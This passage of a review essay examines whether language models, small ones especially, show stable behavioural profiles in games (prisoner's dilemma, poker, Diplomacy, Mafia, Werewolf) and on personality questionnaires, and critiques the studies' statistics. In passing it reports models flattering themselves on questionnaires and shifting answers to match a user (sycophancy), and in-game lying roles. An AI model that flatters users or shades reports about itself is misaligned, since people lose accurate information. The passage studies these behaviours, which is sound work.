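The results at a temperature of 0 show that these scores measure something other than variation between runs. Repeated games are practically identical at that temperature, yet Qwen without messages scored 0.5236 in five of the six settings, and Granite did so in all six. A cooperation rate that alternates between 0 and 100 per cent gives exactly this score. Both players therefore almost certainly followed a predictable pattern, cooperating in one round, defecting in the next and continuing to alternate. Their conditional cooperation rates would then be 0 after mutual cooperation and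 1 after mutual defection, the reverse of tit-for-tat in both cases.

If the same alternation explains the results at the usual temperature of 0.8, Qwen's score of 0.37 in the neutral setting means its cooperation rate swung by about 70 percentage points between rounds. The score can also miss alternation. If one player cooperates in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, half the players cooperate in every round and the score is 0.

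Messages made play steadier, but the scores don't show whether separate runs became more alike or whether the models cooperated more. Constant defection gets the same score as constant cooperation. Lore and Heydari accept this because they think a steady pattern is easier to predict and correct, even if the outcome is poor. That is a good reason to prefer steady play to random play, but regular alternation between cooperation and defection is just as easy to predict.

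The study's best evidence for default profiles is the gap between the two pairs of models. Qwen and Granite scored much higher than Falcon and Gemma under all three wordings, although thorough rewording halved Qwen's score. Falcon and Gemma left little room for improvement, since the average of 100 games has a standard error of up to 0.05. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the two 7-billion-parameter models are on opposite sides of it. But the setting also matters, since Qwen scored only 0.04 when the prompt described a team.

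The effect of messages was less robust. Under the thoroughly reworded prompt, messages significantly raised Gemma's score in the team setting. At a temperature of 0, Falcon always made the same move in every setting without messages, but messages raised its score in the "social" setting from 0 to 0.43. Lore and Heydari also placed 50 players in a network, where each player chose its moves towards all its neighbours in a single reply. Messages lowered scores in these networks by 0.02 at most, and limiting messages to one word made Qwen and Gemma less steady in some networks.

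### Risk-taking in poker

Each model in that experiment played only against itself, so the experiment could not show whether a profile stays the same against different opponents. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with no-limit Texas hold'em poker, but on six frontier models rather than small ones.

In this form of poker, before any shared cards appear, players receive two private cards and decide whether to pay to enter the hand. Rong and colleagues recorded how often a model entered at this stage, which they call participation, and how often it raised the bet, which they call proactiveness. Each session lasted 100 hands, and each player began with 1,000 chips.

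At first, copies of one model filled all six seats, and each model played 30 sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18 to 23 per cent of hands and raised in about 6 to 15 per cent. GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent and raised in 21 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro came in between.

Rong and colleagues report that the models differed from each other more than any one model varied between sessions, but they give no intraclass correlation. A rough calculation supports their claim for the models that are furthest apart. If a model enters 20 per cent of hands on average, chance in the deal alone gives its session rates a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5.4 and the cautious models would therefore show in almost any single session, but telling the three cautious models apart would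 take many sessions.

In the mixed games, each of the six models took one seat. Four showed no significant change in how often they entered or raised. With 30 sessions of each kind, the comparison would usually have detected a shift of about 4 points if sessions varied by little more than chance, so these four profiles probably stayed much the same against different opponents. The other two moved further apart, with GPT-5.4 entering and raising even more often and Gemini doing both even less often.

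Rong and colleagues compare this divergence to social polarisation, but it could happen without either model changing its style. GPT-5.4 had moved from a table of frequent raisers to one with more cautious players, while Gemini had moved the other way. Entering a hand is cheaper when nobody has raised yet, so even with fixed rules for when to enter, a model making GPT-5.4's move would play more hands and one making Gemini's would play fewer.

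Win rates did change in mixed games, where GPT-5.4 won 31 per cent of the hands and Gemini won 8 per cent. When a model played copies of itself, each seat necessarily won about a sixth.

The researchers also raised the larger of the two compulsory bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, without giving the players more chips. Claude's participation fell by an average of 4.75 points per step. GPT-5.4 cut its raises more than its participation, and Gemini barely changed. Rong and colleagues point out that a model may look stable because it is well calibrated or because it ignores risks that should matter. A test of stability therefore needs to include changes that should affect a model's play as well as changes that shouldn't.

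### Labels from Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate, then submit their moves at the same time, and their agreements are not binding. Based on how the models played, the paper labels Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 aggressive, Gemini 2.5 Flash diplomatic and Mistral-Small unpredictable. Mistral-Small is the smallest of the four, at 24 billion parameters, so none of the labels describes a small model.

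The tested model always played France, against six copies of another 24-billion-parameter model, Devstral-Small. Duffy and colleagues measured tone by having a classifier score the negotiation messages from 20 games per model for aggression. Qwen3's score rose as the game went on, Kimi-K2's started high and levelled off, and the other two models' scores stayed below 0.2.

The evidence on broken promises comes from only eight games per model. GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether the model's next orders kept them. By this count, Gemini broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Duffy and colleagues checked the method on 50 messages and found 84 per cent agreement between three judges, which is moderate after correcting for chance. But all three judges were GPT-4o at different temperatures, so the check shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent without establishing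 that its judgements are correct.

The label "unpredictable" has the least evidence behind it. Mistral-Small's tone hardly changed during a game. Its rate of broken promises varied widely between games, but so did the rates of Qwen3 and Gemini. About 35 per cent of Mistral-Small's promises were to support another unit's move, and it broke 76 per cent of those, which accounts for more than half of its broken promises. Models often get support orders wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of Mistral-Small's apparent unreliability may come from mistakes with orders.

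The label "aggressive" partly describes how strongly a model responds to the standard system prompt, which instructed every player to "expand aggressively" and to avoid leaving units where they were. Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 might rank differently without those instructions.

Kimi-K2's behaviour also seemed to depend on its opponent. As France, against Devstral-Small's Italy, it made threats, got what it asked for and invaded anyway. As Turkey, against Russia played by OpenAI's o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and Russia eliminated it. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. When Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) published the paper at AAAI, they kept these labels but no longer called the opponent modelling "sophisticated". Two case studies are too little evidence even for the milder claim,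 because the country and the position on the board changed along with the opponent.

### Hidden roles without a personality

Some games give each player a secret role but no personality. The role still affects what the player says, because a killer has to deceive and a detective has something to report. This makes it hard to separate the model's habits from the demands of the role.

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) score each role separately in a reduced version of the party game Mafia. The four players are one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. The mafioso always kills a villager on the first night, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote to arrest someone. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager usually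 decides the game.

If p is the probability that the mafioso wins, the model of the game is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and the mafioso wins half the time. If d is one point higher than m, the mafioso wins 27 per cent of games when v is 1 and 12 per cent when v is 2.

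Ten models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways, but the formula needs only 30 scores. Costa and Vicente estimated these scores from 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations. They then tested the formula on combinations they had left out of the estimation. The average squared error was 0.0073, 76.6 per cent lower than the error from always guessing 50 per cent.

That comparison overstates the improvement. The mafioso won 35.4 per cent of games, and always guessing that figure would give an average squared error of about 0.0099. The formula's squared error is about 26 per cent lower, and its typical error is 8.5 percentage points instead of 10. With only 100 games per combination, chance alone accounts for nearly 5 points of error, so no formula could get much below that. The three scores do predict something about the models, but much of the difference between combinations remains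 unexplained.

Two of the ten models are small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama was the worst at disclosing its role. In 69.9 per cent of its games as the detective, it never revealed the role at all, whereas GPT-5 Mini revealed it in the first round in 99.8 per cent. But both small models were better detectors than Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, which voted correctly only 50.6 per cent of the time. A single score for social skill would have hidden the difference between Llama's disclosure and its detection.

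Factors unrelated to the model also affected the results. Speaking last raised the mafioso's win rate from 35.4 to 41.5 per cent and the detective's from 64.6 to 71.7 per cent. Players called Bob had a win rate 2.2 percentage points higher than players called Diana. With random names and speaking orders, these effects average out over thousands of games, but in a test of 20 games they could be mistaken for a difference between models.

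Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, separate role from model statistically. They analysed 150 Chinese games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, in which 12 models played as wolves or as members of the village. For each feature of the language, they fitted an equation of this form:

score = model's own baseline + effect of being a wolf + effect of length + error

Cui and colleagues measured the wolf effect by comparing wolves and villagers run by the same model, because every model has its own baseline. They excluded special roles such as the seer, who has inspections to report. That left 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers.

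The wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. Both effects were small, at about one extra match with the researchers' word lists per 1,400 words. Wolves also seemed more emotional, but this difference nearly disappeared when a single Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), was excluded. One wolf used the word to argue that two matching reports were too much of a coincidence, which expresses little emotion.

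In a further experiment, six models each wrote two statements for each of the same 200 points in the games, one as a villager and one as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf statements had 0.164 more matches for words of certainty per 100 words. The role and its instruction can therefore change a model's language even when the conversation stays the same.

Cui and colleagues adjusted for the models' baselines to isolate the language of the role. A study of personas would instead measure those baselines and adjust for role, because otherwise a model that happened to play the wolf more often would appear to use the wolf's language by habit. The competing models that Cui and colleagues name, such as Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5, are all large, so such a study remains to be done for small models.

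### Where a default profile might come from

Rong and colleagues suggest that risk profiles result from all stages of training, including pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training. For example, training a model to avoid overconfident answers might unintentionally make it play poker cautiously. This is plausible, but they do not test it, and their six commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether it is true. Lore and Heydari provide slightly better evidence, because their models are similar in size yet play very differently. This suggests that training or architecture explains the difference, but does not show which.

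There is firmer evidence that later training can set a profile, since the character training by Maiya and colleagues made three small models much more alike. But this does not show that instruction tuning produced the profiles models have on release. Researchers could test this by running the same game on a model before and after instruction tuning. If Qwen alternated only afterwards, pretraining alone could not be the cause. However, a model without instruction tuning may not follow the rules well enough to play.

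Limited ability can look like temperament. In Diplomacy, many models, especially smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time, which looks like caution. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt, cutting Mistral-Small's hold rate from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent and raising Devstral-Small's wins from 3 games in 10 to 9. But these rewrites urged the models to attack, so they would also have worked on a capable but cautious player. Stronger evidence of limited ability is that repeating the legal moves in a short list, without any call for aggression, made Devstral-Small's orders succeed more often. Gemma 3 12B, the only model in the reported ranking that was close to small, came last of 12. Its score is what France would get by surviving to the end with four or five supply centres, after starting with three.

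Leaving past orders out of the prompt also helped, apparently because models tended to repeat them. A model that repeats its past orders can look consistent within a game without having a stable persona.

A profile that comes from limited ability can still count as a persona, but it should weaken when the experimenter makes the game easier to follow, whereas one that comes from a preference for caution should persist.

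The rules for handling invalid answers can also create a profile. In Diplomacy, the program prompts the model again after an invalid order and, if that fails, replaces the order with a hold, so a model that makes many mistakes looks passive. In Mini-Mafia, if a message doesn't begin with text in quotation marks, the program reports to the other players that the speaker remained silent, so bad formatting could explain some of Llama's apparent secrecy.

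Mini-Mafia replaces an invalid vote with a random one, which raises a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4's chance-level record at detecting the mafioso. In an example game that Costa and Vicente print, Claude writes that it is inclined to believe the detective, then votes to arrest her. They treat this as a failure to detect the mafioso, but a random vote after a badly formatted answer would look the same. A count of each model's invalid votes would distinguish the two.

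The poker program instead repeats the prompt up to 60 times until it gets a usable answer, which could also introduce bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once needed 55 retries before it folded a weak hand.

For small models, ability and formatting should be ruled out first as explanations, because these models make more mistakes and the checks are easy. Neither explains the alternation of Qwen and Granite very well. A fixed preference for one answer would produce the same move in every round, and random replacements would not produce a regular cycle. The models may have misread the report of the previous round, but their moves clearly depended on it or on the round before that. This makes the alternation the best candidate in these studies for a default profile in small models. However, both players were copies of one model and always made the same move, so the data cannot show whether each model was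 reversing its own last move or its opponent's. Testing the models against an opponent that always cooperates would settle this, because a model that reverses its own last move would keep alternating, while one that reverses its opponent's would defect in every round.

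## Personality questionnaires and whether they predict conduct

Researchers can also ask a model to describe itself, which takes much less computation than having it play hundreds of games. Most use the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a questionnaire psychologists developed for people. Its scores help identify a persona only if they stay similar when the test is repeated and differ between models, and they are useful for games only if they correlate with how the model plays.

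### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The BFI consists of 44 short statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Likes to cooperate with others". In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) presented the statements one at a time and told each model to rate how much the statement applied to it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), replying with a single digit.

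Nine of the statements measure agreeableness. Five describe an agreeable person and four describe the opposite, such as "Is sometimes rude to others". Researchers subtract the answers to those four from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and then average all nine. This keeps a model that agrees with everything from scoring as highly agreeable. A model that answers 4 to every statement gets (5 × 4 + 4 × 2)/9 = 3.1, which is close to the scale's midpoint of 3.

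Running a questionnaire once gives one score per trait. To check whether the scores are stable, researchers repeat it with a different random seed, wording or order, then report the mean and standard deviation across runs. Tosato and colleagues put the statements in 250 random orders and had a larger model reword each one in 100 ways. They ran most of the experiments at a temperature of 0, so sampling noise could not explain differences between those runs. They also used a 27-statement questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, and collected more than 2 million answers in all.

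### How much the answers move

The study's abstract lists 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, but its methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models of undisclosed size. Six of the 29 were given only a reasoning test. Eleven of the other 23 have up to 10 billion parameters, and three have 12 to 14 billion.

Answers varied less in larger models, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters the standard deviation of an answer was above 0.3, which Tosato and colleagues consider substantial. An average of 0.3 could mean that a model answers 4 in nine question orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth, which seems fairly harmless. It could also mean that seven questions in ten always get the same answer and the other three flip evenly between 2 and 4, which would be more serious. The researchers also point out that some of the improvement with size may be an artefact,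 because larger models gave themselves more extreme scores and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

The order of the questions mattered only when the earlier questions and answers were in the model's context. The design makes this expected, because at a temperature of 0 a question asked in a fresh conversation is the same prompt regardless of earlier questions and should get the same answer. Shuffling the questions therefore measures how much earlier exchanges influence later answers.

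Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history separately, using the reworded questions. Keeping the history greatly increased variability in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, which include all 14 small models, and reduced it in the four larger ones. Larger models may use their earlier answers to stay consistent, while those answers may disrupt the responses of smaller ones, but the researchers did not test why the effect reverses. A repeated game is one long conversation, so a questionnaire that starts a new conversation for each statement may make a small model look steadier than it would be in a game.

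Asking models to reason before they answered also made their answers more variable. In most of the Qwen3 models, some of them small, this happened even though the model became more certain of each digit. This is probably because a written justification nearly determines the answer, but the model writes a different justification each time.

The researchers rewrote statements that make little sense for a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers still varied about as much, so unsuitable questions do not seem to be the main cause of the variability. Answers varied less when the model was assigned the role of a teacher or a Buddhist monk and more when it played a person with schizophrenia, while an antisocial role made no significant difference. The abstract's claim that "misaligned personas" are more variable is therefore weakly supported,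 especially since erratic answers might be part of how the model plays the schizophrenia role.

### Keeping personas in the same order

Personas' scores can change while the differences between them remain. Rank-order stability measures how well personas keep the same order on a trait when the context changes. Suppose a model plays three characters and rates how much each values tradition, once in a neutral context and twice after unrelated conversations. Rank-order stability is high if the characters stay in the same order all three times.

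| Persona | Neutral | After a chess game | After a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Soldier | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Gambler | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

After the chess game, every score is lower but the order is the same. After the joke, the monk and the soldier have changed places. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of personas and d is the change in a persona's rank. The chess game gives a value of 1. The joke moves two personas by one rank each, so the value is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A complete reversal would give −1. Three personas are too few for a real test, because a random order would match the original one time in six.

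The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* applies this idea to a population of simulated characters. Each model plays every character and answers two questionnaires about ten personal values, such as tradition, power and benevolence, in many contexts. The leaderboard covers the values models express in assigned roles, not the Big Five traits of their default profiles.

| Model | Parameters | Rank-order stability |
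|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 0.719 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (long-context version) | 14 billion | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.554 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.310 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7 billion | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (comparison) | 70 billion | 0.810 |
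| Qwen3 235B (comparison) | 235 billion | 0.679 |
| Dummy entry | none | −0.009 |

Some small models score nearly as high as the best large ones, while others do no better than the dummy. Size predicts scores within the Llama family but is a poor guide overall, since Qwen3 8B scores higher than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Phi-4 scores far lower than models a third of its size. The list includes no models released after 2025, so it doesn't show how later small models perform.

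A model can also be stable without answering the way the questionnaire's theory predicts. People who value tradition, for example, tend to value conformity too, and the leaderboard measures how far a model's answers depart from the expected arrangement of values. Qwen3 8B departs further than Llama 3.1 8B (0.199 against 0.178), although its personas keep their order more consistently.

### Steady self-descriptions

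Other studies find default profiles that hardly change. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff gave personality questionnaires to seven models and 70 people. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* lists the models as ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Orca 2. Phi-3 and Orca 2 have at most 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 come in both small and larger versions.

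The researchers tested each model ten times and got fairly constant profiles, according to the news agency Mediafax. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, in *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* ("Does artificial intelligence have a personality?"), reports a correlation of 0.88 between Big Five results one day apart, similar to typical values for people. Only one chatbot took this second test, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026).

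Whether a correlation of 0.88 is strong evidence of a persona depends on what the researchers correlated. If they compared one chatbot's scores or answers on the two days, a high value mainly shows that the chatbot again rated itself high on some traits and low on others. Two different models' results could correlate just as highly. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, another *Scientific Reports* paper, provides figures for checking this. It reports BFI scores for three commercial models of undisclosed size, each tested 20 times. The table shows the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

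| Model or group | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

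Across the five traits, the correlation between any two of these models is 0.91 to 0.97. Even GPT-5 and the average person correlate at 0.90. A retest correlation of 0.88 within one model therefore does not show that the model has a distinctive profile.

The agreeableness scores pose the biggest problem for research on cooperation because the three models' averages differ by only 0.03. That is much less than a single model's scores vary between runs, so the intraclass correlation for this trait would be close to zero. Extraversion does separate GPT-3.5 Turbo from the other two models. Körner and colleagues also found clear differences between their models on questionnaires, but these were less pronounced in ratings of the models' free descriptions of themselves.

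In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tested seven models at two points in time and found that the answers of Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent between the two than those of GPT-4.

### Social desirability

Models look alike partly because they tend to describe themselves favourably. In Körner's study they rated themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make a good impression social desirability bias. *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found this bias in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2, with a stronger effect in newer and larger models. The models could recognise a personality test from five of its questions with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and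 their scores became more favourable when the context made clear that they were taking one.

Instruction tuning probably produces much of this profile in small models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, before and after tuning. The tuned versions scored higher on openness (by about 1.5 standard deviations) and agreeableness (about 0.5), and lower on neuroticism (about 1). Their scores also varied less on every trait except agreeableness.

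This fits the idea that later training gives a model its default profile, but an untuned model may fail to follow the instruction to rate itself. If it picks digits at random, its scores will be noisy and average about 3 on every trait. A tuned model that follows the instructions and gives favourable answers would then look more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, so the comparison can't show that tuning changed the model's personality.

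### Testing self-descriptions against behaviour

Han and colleagues then tested whether self-descriptions predict behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, the six small ones and six larger ones such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They added a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and pursuit of goals) to the BFI and measured behaviour with four tasks.

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
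- **Social bias.** The model matches words for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews the answer and states its confidence again. One score compares its initial confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The score records whether it changes its answer to match.

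The researchers ran each item 27 times, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats of each combination. They used regressions to estimate how each trait related to each of the five behavioural scores, then checked whether the direction of each relationship matched findings about people. Only about 24 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent that chance would give.

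For the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43 to 50 per cent of the relationships between traits and scores had the expected direction. The figure was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, but only the last was clearly better than chance. Six traits and five scores give at most 30 relationships per model, so the standard error from chance alone is at least 9 percentage points. The results for small models are therefore compatible with no connection between questionnaire answers and conduct, but they don't rule out a weak one.

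The analysis would also miss some real connections. It relates variation in each model's self-descriptions to variation in that model's behaviour, after adjusting for temperature and system prompt. Most of the remaining variation is chance differences between runs. If the questionnaire and the task take place in separate conversations, there is no reason to expect an unusually agreeable self-description in one to match unusually sycophantic behaviour in the other, even if agreeable models are generally more sycophantic. Han and colleagues also pooled the models, which allows comparisons between them, but 12 models are few for estimating the effects of six traits.

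Their prompting experiment avoids this problem by changing the models' self-descriptions on purpose. They used three prompting methods to tell the models to be agreeable, then tested how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy predicted which runs had received the instruction. Under one method, each increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received the instruction by about 50, while sycophancy hardly changed the odds. One of the other methods had a significant effect on sycophancy, but it was much smaller than the effect on the questionnaire. Telling the models to show self-regulation also changed their self-descriptions without reliably changing how many cards they turned over.

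This is good evidence that prompting can change what a model writes about itself much more than what it does. But sycophancy is only one way of being agreeable, and none of the tasks was a game of cooperation. Hedrih's *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others* (2026) reports that agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in the study that gave the BFI to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a study of 18 models in which using prompts to change the models' measured personality also changed how they completed some tasks. The larger instruction-tuned models imitated human traits most accurately, so small models may show a weaker link between measured personality and behaviour.

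### How a steady score can predict so little

Unstable answers can produce a steady score because the score averages them. Suppose each answer has a standard deviation of 0.6, as it would if it moved up or down by one point in 36 per cent of runs. If the answers vary independently, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.6/√9 = 0.2, and averaging that score over 20 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04. Answers that influence each other within a conversation may move together, and averaging then reduces the variation less.

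A steady score can still be a poor predictor if all models have nearly the same one. Unreliable measurement weakens a correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour)

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation. Suppose the models' true agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The reliability of one questionnaire is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. If the reliability of the cooperation rate is 0.8 and the true correlation between agreeableness and cooperation is 0.6, researchers who give each model one questionnaire should expect a correlation of about 0.24. Averaging 20 questionnaires per model raises the expected correlation to 0.49.

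Even then, a correlation of 0.49 among 12 models would not be statistically significant. A study would need about 30 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If training teaches models to describe themselves favourably without changing how they play, the true correlation may be much lower than 0.6, and averaging would not raise it.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, compared them with large samples of people, and reached the conclusion in the title. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk. The result is evidence against using a questionnaire as a substitute for observing behaviour, but the study did not directly measure whether agreeable models cooperate more in repeated games. Testing that in small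 models would require each model's average questionnaire score and its cooperation rate in separate games against varied opponents.

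## What an assigned role does to play

When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-descriptions changed far more than their behaviour. Games test an assigned role more strictly, because the experimenter can ignore what the model says about itself and look only at its moves. The results so far seem to conflict. In a chess experiment, a style instruction changed most of the moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two small models cooperated throughout most matches, although their assigned characters included a profiteer, a cynic and a man seeking revenge. The roles range from life stories that never mention the game to instructions on how to play it, which probably explains much of the conflict.

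### Characters with a life story

For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a few sentences of background. One is a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and another is a retired fisherman who gives more than he receives. Four open models each played every character: Ministral 3 3B, Gemma 4 E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters), Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 14B. The opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model of undisclosed size, with no assigned character or strategy.

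In each of 15 rounds, the players exchanged messages in European Portuguese and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so splitting counted as cooperation and stealing as defection. The prompt told the model to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair".

Both players split in about 74 per cent of the 2,400 rounds. One split and the other stole in fewer than 11 per cent, so both stole in about 15 per cent or more. The characters themselves therefore split between about 74 and 85 per cent of the time.

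Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the characters on the Big Five and sorted them into five groups. Mutual splitting was most common among the Prosocial (trusting and generous), Principled (dutiful and reliable) and Reactive (anxious, hurt or desperate) characters. It was less common among the Self-Interested characters and least common among the Analytical ones, who were also the most likely to steal from an opponent who split.

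Play also depended on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models split less consistently and used a wider range of strategies. A selfish life story thus had less visible effect on Phi-4 and Ministral, which seem to cooperate by default. But the study had no condition without a character, so it cannot show how the models play by default or whether having a character raised or lowered cooperation.

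The evidence for the ranking of the groups is also weak. The 160 sessions cover each combination of character, model and temperature only once, so it is unknown whether a character would play the same way twice. The Analytical group has only two members, with eight sessions each. One is a philosophy student who keeps her distance and analyses before acting. The other is an economics student who likes to bet and would rather risk a lot for a big win than play safe. He is hardly analytical, and his taste for risky wins nearly describes a decision to steal.

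The strategy labels also add little. Under the published rule, an agent counts as a grim trigger player if it split in the first round and always stole after some round in which the opponent stole. A steal by the opponent in round 15, the last round, automatically meets the second condition because no rounds follow it. Any agent that split in the first round, stole at least once and faced a steal in round 15 therefore gets the label, even if it had forgiven several earlier steals.

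The agents' words roughly matched their moves. Talk of friendship tended to accompany splitting, and talk of revenge was most common when both players stole. But an agent may talk about revenge only because its opponent has just stolen from it, so this pattern doesn't show that a vengeful character caused the stealing.

### Putting a questionnaire between character and strategy

A model given a life story must infer how the character would play the game. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested whether a questionnaire helps with this inference. Its 50 characters had one-line descriptions, such as a geopolitical strategist, a genealogist and a child laughing at a street performer. The game was PERIL, a contest for world domination modelled on the board game Risk.

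Before the game, each language model set weights from 0 to 100 for a list of simple rules, such as attacking when it has at least twice as many units as the defender. A program, rather than the model, then chose each move at random, favouring those with higher weights.

In the direct method, the model read the character description and the list of rules, and wrote the weights itself. In the questionnaire method, it rated its agreement, in character, with statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". Strong agreement with that statement added 2 points to rules that favour quiet regions and weak opponents, and took 2 points from the opposite rules. The researchers converted the totals into weights. The model never saw which rules a statement affected.

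This should make a character's strategy more coherent, because one answer changes related rules together, often in several phases of the game. With the direct method, a model that gives "attack the weakest player" a high weight must separately give "attack the strongest player" a low one, and then do the same for placing and moving units.

The evidence that the questionnaire works depends on how consistency is defined. GPT-4o-mini used each character's description to rate their strategic thinking, military expertise and likely skill at PERIL. When GPT-4o set the weights through the questionnaire, these ratings correlated with the characters' results at 0.39 to 0.49, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for the direct method. For Llama 3 8B, the only small model in the study, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.42 with the questionnaire and −0.06 to 0.16 without it. Only four of Llama's 12 questionnaire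 correlations were statistically significant, so the improvement is likely but modest.

Licato and colleagues also checked whether opposite rules received clearly different weights. The questionnaire produced a larger contrast than the direct method in 14 of 15 pairs for GPT-4o, but a smaller one in 14 of 15 for Llama 3 8B. A plausible reason is that the small model agreed with contradictory statements, so the added and subtracted points cancelled out.

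The direct method did better on a third measure, the repeatability of the rankings. The researchers ran each tournament twice, and the characters' final rankings correlated at 0.52 between the two direct runs but only 0.28 between the two questionnaire runs. The direct method gave characters fairly repeatable strengths, but these had little to do with their descriptions. For small models, the questionnaire seems to tie play more closely to the description without making the strategy more coherent.

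### Roles with a stake in the outcome

Some roles give the player an interest that can conflict with the payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of one model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose once between a green action and a harmful or passive one, such as clean production or pollution, without seeing the others' choices.

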